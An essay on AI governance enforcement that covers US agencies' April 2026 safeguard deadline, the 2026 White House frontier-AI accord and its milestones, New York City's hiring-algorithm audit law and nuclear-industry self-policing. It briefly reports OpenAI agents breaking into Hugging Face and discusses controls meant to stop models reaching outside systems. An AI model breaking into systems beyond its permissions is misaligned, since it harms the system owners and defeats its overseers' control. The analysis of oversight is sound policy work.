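The first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic under the agreements described earlier, left in February 2025. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a remit that emphasised national security risks and American competitiveness. Its ability to test models can be measured by how many skilled testers it keeps, what access companies give them, and whether staff can finish work they have started when priorities change. The new name does not by itself reduce that ability.

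### The April 2026 deadline

The safeguards for high-impact AI include testing before use, an assessment of likely effects, monitoring for harm, training for staff, and a way for people to appeal. Together they require much more work than publishing a plan. Shortly after the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports these results:

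| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported applying all the safeguards, with one high-impact use in its inventory |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or retired them |
| NASA | Reported safeguards for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed that monitoring plans and an independent review were unfinished |
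| State | Retired one high-impact use and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact and had not met all the requirements for another |
| Energy | Reclassified both of the high-impact uses it had in operation |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses |
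| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

This evidence covers 15 of the 28 agencies, so it doesn't give an overall compliance rate. The reported successes rely on the agencies' own accounts. Completing nine entries for each of 90 uses takes effort, but a patient couldn't tell from those entries whether staff at Veterans Affairs did enough testing to catch mistakes made by an AI tool that helps review colonoscopy results.

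Outsiders cannot easily judge whether a reclassification is justified. The two uses that the Department of Energy reclassified were Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a tool for building similar assistants, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A general office assistant is probably not high-impact if staff use it to summarise meetings, but it could be if they use it to decide who gets security clearance. Reclassifying the two uses removed the duty to apply the safeguards, so the department should publish a reason that lets readers tell whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding the safeguards.

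Agencies could also ask their chief AI officer to waive a safeguard if it would seriously obstruct important work, but they disclosed few such waivers. One, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, excused a document search tool from independent review, although the Department of Energy had not classified the tool as high-impact.

Homeland Security's missing inventory update matters more than most because the department uses AI to identify people. Its Mobile Fortify app lets officers photograph someone and match the image against a database. Without an updated inventory, the public could not check which safeguards the department had applied to the app. The department might have completed the tests without publishing anything, but someone the app misidentified would have no way to know whether it had.

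A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days, following a 43-day shutdown in 2025. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this did not excuse missing a legal obligation, because officials had known the deadline. Excluding both shutdowns, the department still had roughly nine months of the year's notice. The shutdown could explain why staff missed the last steps, but it is a poor explanation if they had not started.

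A lack of systems is a less convincing explanation in Transportation's case. The department's 2025 plan described an expert committee that reviewed AI uses and a database that tracked high-impact decisions, waivers and plans for reducing risk. The department therefore should have had much of the information needed for an updated inventory. The database may have been incomplete, or someone whose approval was needed for publication may not have given it, in which case more technical staff would not have helped.

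### The British register

The UK has a similar transparency duty. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish records explaining what their algorithmic tools do and how officials use them. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that public bodies had published only 33 records by January.

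The register has grown since then, but the number of records means little without knowing how many tools departments use. Thirty-three records would be good coverage of 40 tools but very poor coverage of 1,000. The committee also found that about half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. This supports the view that departments published few records because they lacked specialist staff. However, writing a record takes far less specialist work than testing a tool, so low publication probably also reflects low priority.

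### Capacity or priority?

If capacity determines results, larger and better-staffed agencies should do more under the same rule. The 2022 inventories fit this well. Among agencies and sub-agencies with more than 400 employees, 47 of 125 (38%) had published AI uses, compared with five of 95 (5%) smaller ones. But small agencies were also less likely to have any AI to report, so the effect of size must be smaller than this gap.

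The 2024 plans fit the administrative capacity explanation less well. All 24 CFO Act agencies published one, but only six of the 11 other agencies with more than 1,000 employees (55%) published a plan or a statement that they had no covered AI. If all 35 of these agencies are among the 86 top-level bodies, then 25 of the remaining 51 (49%) published a plan or statement. Outside the CFO Act group, having more than 1,000 employees therefore made little difference.

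A plausible explanation is that the White House has more influence over the CFO Act agencies. They work closely with OMB, while many of the other 11, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, are regulators that Congress made partly independent of the president. These regulators might have had enough staff to write a plan but treated other deadlines as more urgent than OMB's.

An audit of central government offices gives another reason to doubt that resources were decisive. GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) found that the responsible offices had fully implemented all 13 of the Executive Order 14110 requirements it examined, which were due by the end of March 2024. OMB, for instance, issued its memorandum on agencies' use of AI on time, though in 2020 it had been about 16 months late with its memorandum on regulating AI.

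The 13 requirements were comparatively easy to finish. GAO chose ones with clear deliverables from an order with more than 100 requirements, and six central offices and agencies had to carry them out. Several involved convening a group, issuing guidance or considering an option. GAO also counted late work as fully implemented. The General Services Administration issued its framework for approving new cloud technology on 27 June 2024, although it was due in January.

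GAO's auditors could examine internal documents and interview officials, whereas the Stanford researchers relied on public evidence, which explains part of the difference between GAO's 100% and the 27% from 2022. Even so, agencies seem to complete short tasks that have a named owner and the president's attention. This supports the explanation that agencies issue documents on time when the task is narrow and a priority.

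Capacity depends partly on priority, because leaders can assign people to tasks they care about. OMB's new director of AI showed attention to the issue and added to the staff working on it. But assigning people this way works better for one memorandum than for continuous work at dozens of agencies. A senior official can lend three people to a drafting team for a month, but an agency cannot monitor 90 medical and administrative tools that way, because the monitoring has to continue after the official has moved on.

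The April 2026 results are a closer test of that continuous work, and they are mixed. Veterans Affairs had 90 high-impact uses in operation and reported on all of them, while NASA had not finished with one. Veterans Affairs is much larger, so it may have had more people to do the work. It also runs hospitals, where staff already check whether new medical tools are safe, so the rule may have fit its routines better.

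Comparing individual agencies would separate these explanations better. Researchers could take agencies that published their plans on time, and so had evidently prioritized the rule, and check whether those with more trained testers per high-impact tool completed more of the safeguards. If they did, capacity would be the likelier explanation. If the number of testers made no difference, researchers should look at who had the authority to delay or stop a tool.

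Published plans are weak evidence that practice has changed. Of the 42 agencies with full compliance plans in 2024, 25 had internal guidance on generative AI. Only 14 reported safeguards and oversight for it, and nine explained how they had put those safeguards in place. Wang and colleagues warn that short deadlines and a tight focus on compliance could encourage "compliance theater", a form of decoupling in which agencies produce the right documents without exercising much leadership.

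The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued any AI use that fell short of the rules, and Veterans Affairs took four high-impact uses out of operation. The requirement changed what the government did if staff stopped these tools because a test found a fault, but it changed only the paperwork if managers had already planned to replace them. Agencies could show which happened by publishing the test result and the reason for each withdrawal.

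## Audits, deadlines and penalties

A stalled commitment usually needs pressure from someone outside the daily work. Suppose an AI developer promised a year ago to test every new model for its ability to break into computers, and nobody has started. A regulator could set a date for the first test, send in an auditor, fine the company for each untested model, or make a board committee accountable for the tests.

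| Measure | How it helps | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Someone has to decide by a known day whether to do the work, postpone it or drop it | The people who are late can move the date, or meet it with a document |
| Audit | Someone who did not do the work produces evidence about it | The company limits what the auditor sees, or ignores the findings |
| Penalty | Neglecting the work becomes more expensive | Nobody detects the breach, or the fine is smaller than the saving |
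| Board duty | Named directors have to answer for the result | Directors hear of problems too late, or have no obligation to act |

Deadlines have already failed in two ways. EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems less than a week before the main ones were due to take effect, and some US agencies met their April 2026 deadline by reclassifying a tool.

Penalties depend heavily on audits. Suppose the tests cost the developer $2 million a year and the fine for skipping them is $5 million. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the expected fine is $500,000, so a company that cared only about money would skip the tests. The regulator could make skipping them more expensive than running them by raising the fine above $20 million, or by keeping it at $5 million and using audits to raise the chance of detection above 40%. Audits in turn work only if the commitment is clear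 enough for an auditor to tell whether the developer has broken it.

### The text of the 2026 White House accord

The 2026 White House accord includes audits and a board duty, but the signed text has no deadlines or penalties. President Trump signed the one-page document on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. The accord describes four layers of "controls and audits" for each company:

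1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
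4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the document creates no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. It does not specify who counts as independent, how auditors should test, or what the board committee must do about a serious fault, and companies don't have to publish the results.

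Connor Martin, who used to work for the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, makes a sharper criticism in the Council on Foreign Relations article *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. His old committee could accept a company's promise only if it was effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the excerpt reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, he points out that the accord uses "will" only in its promise to hold meetings, and introduces the four layers with "we believe each company should". That wording states a belief, so no one can prove that a company broke it.

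Martin's reading is slightly too harsh, because the accord ends with the statement that the companies "are committed to doing this". A company that ignored the four layers would clearly have broken that commitment, but one that did a little of each could easily claim to have kept it.

Supporters see the loose wording as an advantage. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the framework a positive step in many ways but also raises questions that it leaves open. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a significant positive step" (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). The best argument for this side, made in the National Law Review article, is that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer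 than a detailed technical rule. Banks and manufacturers already work under similar arrangements.

Critics doubt that companies will interpret the accord's wording strictly. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the accord "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define safety for themselves, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, noted that it leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. Senator Elizabeth Warren told reporters that self-regulation was "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

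Nautilus also reports that the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that the accord doesn't include any slowdown in AI development, although several signatories had endorsed one that month. This omission fits the pattern in earlier commitments, since a company can pay for all four layers without holding back a model.

### The December milestones

On the day of the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report. Some of the missing detail arrived on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The White House statement, as CNA (2026) reports it, distinguishes between what the companies agreed to do and what they hope to do:

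| Date | Milestone | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

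The board review has the weakest wording. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's coverage, says the companies promised to set up the committee by the end of January. The White House wording is softer, since a company whose committee first meets in April could say it had aimed for January. The softer wording matters because the committee is the only one of the four layers with any authority over the chief executive.

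The dates are still an improvement on the September text. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. On 1 January, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. In 2023 nobody could ask such a simple question about the companies' promise to empower their trust and safety teams.

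But these milestones mark the start of the work. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December meets the auditor milestone, even if the auditor doesn't examine a model until the summer. The milestones include no date for a first audit or for fixing any problems it finds. The process due in December is also a plan for controls, and according to IT之家, the parties have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover.

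The order is also awkward because companies hire the auditor a month before they need minimum standards. A good auditor could use January to point out gaps in the draft standards. But if the auditor helps write them, it may later be reluctant to report that they were too weak.

### What could happen to a company that misses one

The task force's leaders have told AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, that warning also covered late incident reports and poor corrective action. The accord has named owners in government, since the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on it. However, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That meeting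 started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The last milestones fall less than two weeks before the period ends, leaving little time to investigate a company that misses them.

Under existing law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which may include breaking a public promise. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who previously worked on responsible AI policy at Google, called this the main enforcement mechanism he knew of. He thought companies also had commercial reasons to comply, because people are sceptical of AI and will use it more if they trust the developer.

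The FTC can enforce some parts of the accord much more easily than others. If a company announced that it had hired an auditor when it hadn't, the case would be fairly simple. It would be harder to prove that a company deceived anyone by promising "robust internal controls" and having weak ones, and harder still to prove that it never aimed to hold a board meeting. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order against the company and can seek fines if the company breaks that order.

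The FTC's chairman is one of the task force's leaders (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). This could speed up enforcement, since he will hear early about missed milestones. But he would also have to decide whether to take action that could discredit an agreement he helps run and the president signed. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency (The News International, 2026, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*). That would make it much harder for a company to keep a bad result private.

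Shareholders might enforce the board's duty by suing directors. Delaware law, which governs the many large American companies incorporated there, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. In 2019 the state's supreme court allowed a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, partly because the board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety. An AI company's directors could face a similar claim if they never discussed the safety of its models. But such cases are hard to win and normally begin after the harm has occurred. A committee that meets four times a year and reads its reports would probably satisfy the courts even if it never delayed a launch.

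### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, gives an audit duty legal force. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion must have had an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

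The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it could miss a tool that ranks older applicants too low.

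In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. A determined applicant could therefore find a published audit for fewer than 5% of the employers.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have stopped using them because of the law, which would count as a success. The law also applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, the tool's score must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a conclusion that people reached in another way. Each employer decides whether this describes its hiring. If a recruiter looks briefly at each CV after a tool has ranked them, the employer can conclude that it needs no audit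 and publish nothing. Outsiders then can't distinguish it from an employer that is ignoring the law, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have asked employers directly, but it relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's first two years of enforcement. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. When the auditors tested the city's telephone helpline, three quarters of their calls about these tools never reached the department. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it checked, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

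A complaint system suits this law badly because rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them low, whereas tenants can tell when their heating is off. If the employer broke the law by not telling applicants about the tool, they are even less likely to complain.

An employer owes up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of illegal use counts separately. Using a tool illegally for a whole year could cost up to $546,500 ($500 + 364 × $1,500). With a 1% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is at most about $5,500, which may well be less than the cost of an audit and a lawyer. Higher fines would have helped less than having the department regularly ask employers which tools they used and why they considered those tools exempt.

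### Newer laws for AI developers

Lawmakers have since written binding rules for the companies that build the most capable models. Three of these rules have similar aims but very different penalties.

| Law | Main duties for developers | Who checks | Maximum fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a frontier safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report serious incidents | State attorney general, with incident reports going to the emergency services office | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
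| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Document all models, and for the riskiest also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 |

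For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about 53 minutes of sales, while a fine of 3% of annual revenue equals about 11 days. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can gather its own evidence, which the New York City department rarely tried to do, by demanding documents and by evaluating the model or appointing experts to do so.

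None of these laws has much of an enforcement record yet. The RAISE Act doesn't apply until January, so New York has had nothing to enforce. By early December, the Commission had had its powers for only four months, which is probably too little time to complete an investigation and impose a fine. Its small evaluation team is also a reason to expect few cases at first.

The state laws may have more influence than their fines suggest because they make voluntary frameworks legally enforceable. Under SB 53, a company can violate the law by ignoring part of its published framework, something it could do without legal consequences in 2024. But a cautious lawyer might respond by removing every specific promise, leaving a vaguer document to enforce. The attorney general could prevent this only by challenging frameworks that lack the minimum content the law requires.

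### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best-known success of industry self-policing. American nuclear utilities founded it in 1979 to set standards and inspect one another's plants, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down that March. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined.

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years, including experienced staff from other utilities who can recognize a badly kept control room and are hard to mislead. INPO grades the plant and keeps the grade confidential, but for many years its president revealed the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a closed session at an annual meeting. An executive with a poor plant therefore had to sit among peers who knew it. The industry's mutual insurer also took the grades into account, so a bad inspection cost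 the utility money.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, takes its title from the utilities' belief that a serious accident at one plant could close every plant. This belief gave each company an interest in its neighbours' safety. INPO also had the backing of a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant. In 1987 the regulator closed Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, after it learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the problem fixed. Peer pressure evidently worked better once the plant was closed and losing money every day. INPO then wrote to the utility's board criticising senior management, and the president and chief executive soon left.

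Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, but federal regulation also became stricter, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. Both INPO and the regulator still missed serious damage that took years to form at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure.

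AI executives have proposed similar arrangements. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies test one another's models before release, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority, which a federal regulator oversees, supervises American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them.

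The nuclear comparison fails in several respects. Most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies with regulated prices, so a company in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Florida to run a safer plant. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a rival's engineer who inspects an unreleased model may learn how to copy it. Nuclear engineers also largely agreed on what they were trying to prevent and could measure temperature and pressure, while AI researchers still argue over how to tell whether a model is aligned. A reactor needs a licence to operate, but no US agency licenses frontier models, so an American equivalent of INPO for AI would lack the regulator that made INPO credible.

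The companies' fates are partly linked. Common Dreams notes that Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed incidents of their own after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If the next incident could lead Congress to restrict all of them, each would have reason to worry about the least careful company. But a company might also expect to gain customers after a rival's accident, which was hardly possible for a nuclear utility.

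### How system cards became routine

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model. It describes what the model can do, how staff tested it and which safeguards they added. The idea grew out of "model cards", short standard descriptions that a team of mostly Google researchers proposed in 2019. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and several leading developers now publish one, or a similar document, with each major model.

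Publishing model cards fits unusually well into a company's existing work. Staff have to test a new model anyway, and the launch gives them a deadline. Someone on the launch team is responsible for assembling the results and can copy the structure of an earlier card. Part of the card also serves as marketing, and publishing it almost never requires the company to hold back a product.

Outsiders can also tell within a day if a card is missing. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published its model card only weeks later, after critics had complained. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. These cases show that a company in a hurry may publish a card late or not at all, but also that outsiders can notice quickly without an inspector. Under Local Law 144, by contrast, they can't be sure that a missing audit is a violation,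 because the employer may have had nothing to audit.

But the check covers only whether a card exists. The company decides which tests to describe, and readers can't see the ones it left out. A card can report that a model performed a dangerous task in 12% of attempts without saying what result would have stopped the release. Companies now routinely publish evidence in system cards, which is easier than agreeing beforehand to act on it. In California, SB 53 now gives this publication legal backing by requiring a report with each new frontier model.

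### When an audit becomes a ritual

The sociologist Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often reassure people without telling them much. An auditor who can't easily judge the quality of the work instead examines the systems meant to control that quality and checks that the forms are complete. The organisation then learns to produce good forms, which is a case of means-ends decoupling.

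The third layer of the White House accord could easily lead to this outcome. The auditor assesses whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer intends an automated filter to flag 60% of a model's attempts to reach outside computers. An auditor who finds that it flags 61% can truthfully report that it operates as intended, even though it misses 39%. The minimum standards due in January could prevent this, but only if they specify how well a control must work.

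Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, made a similar point two weeks before the signing. She told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluation could end up as "a checkbox exercise" without measurement standards, mandatory repairs, clear responsibilities and a way to tell outsiders about failed checks. The accord gives the board committee responsibility for repairs but mostly leaves the other problems to future meetings.

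Who pays the auditor may matter as much as what the auditor checks. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested this with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates. The researchers' teams took their own measurements and found that 59% did.

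The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a random half of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The reduction probably depended on the state regulator's power to close plants that polluted heavily. The experiment is strong evidence that audits can change behavior, and that the ordinary commercial arrangement can make them almost worthless.

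Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, as is usual. The six signatories could instead pay into a common fund and let the task force's working group assign evaluators, with a second team repeating a sample of the tests. There may be too few qualified evaluators to give the working group a real choice, and companies would worry about showing unreleased models to strangers. In Gujarat, a second team could put a probe in the same chimney and get a comparable number. For AI, repeat testing would work best on narrow tests with a clear result, such as whether a model reached a server it was told to leave alone.
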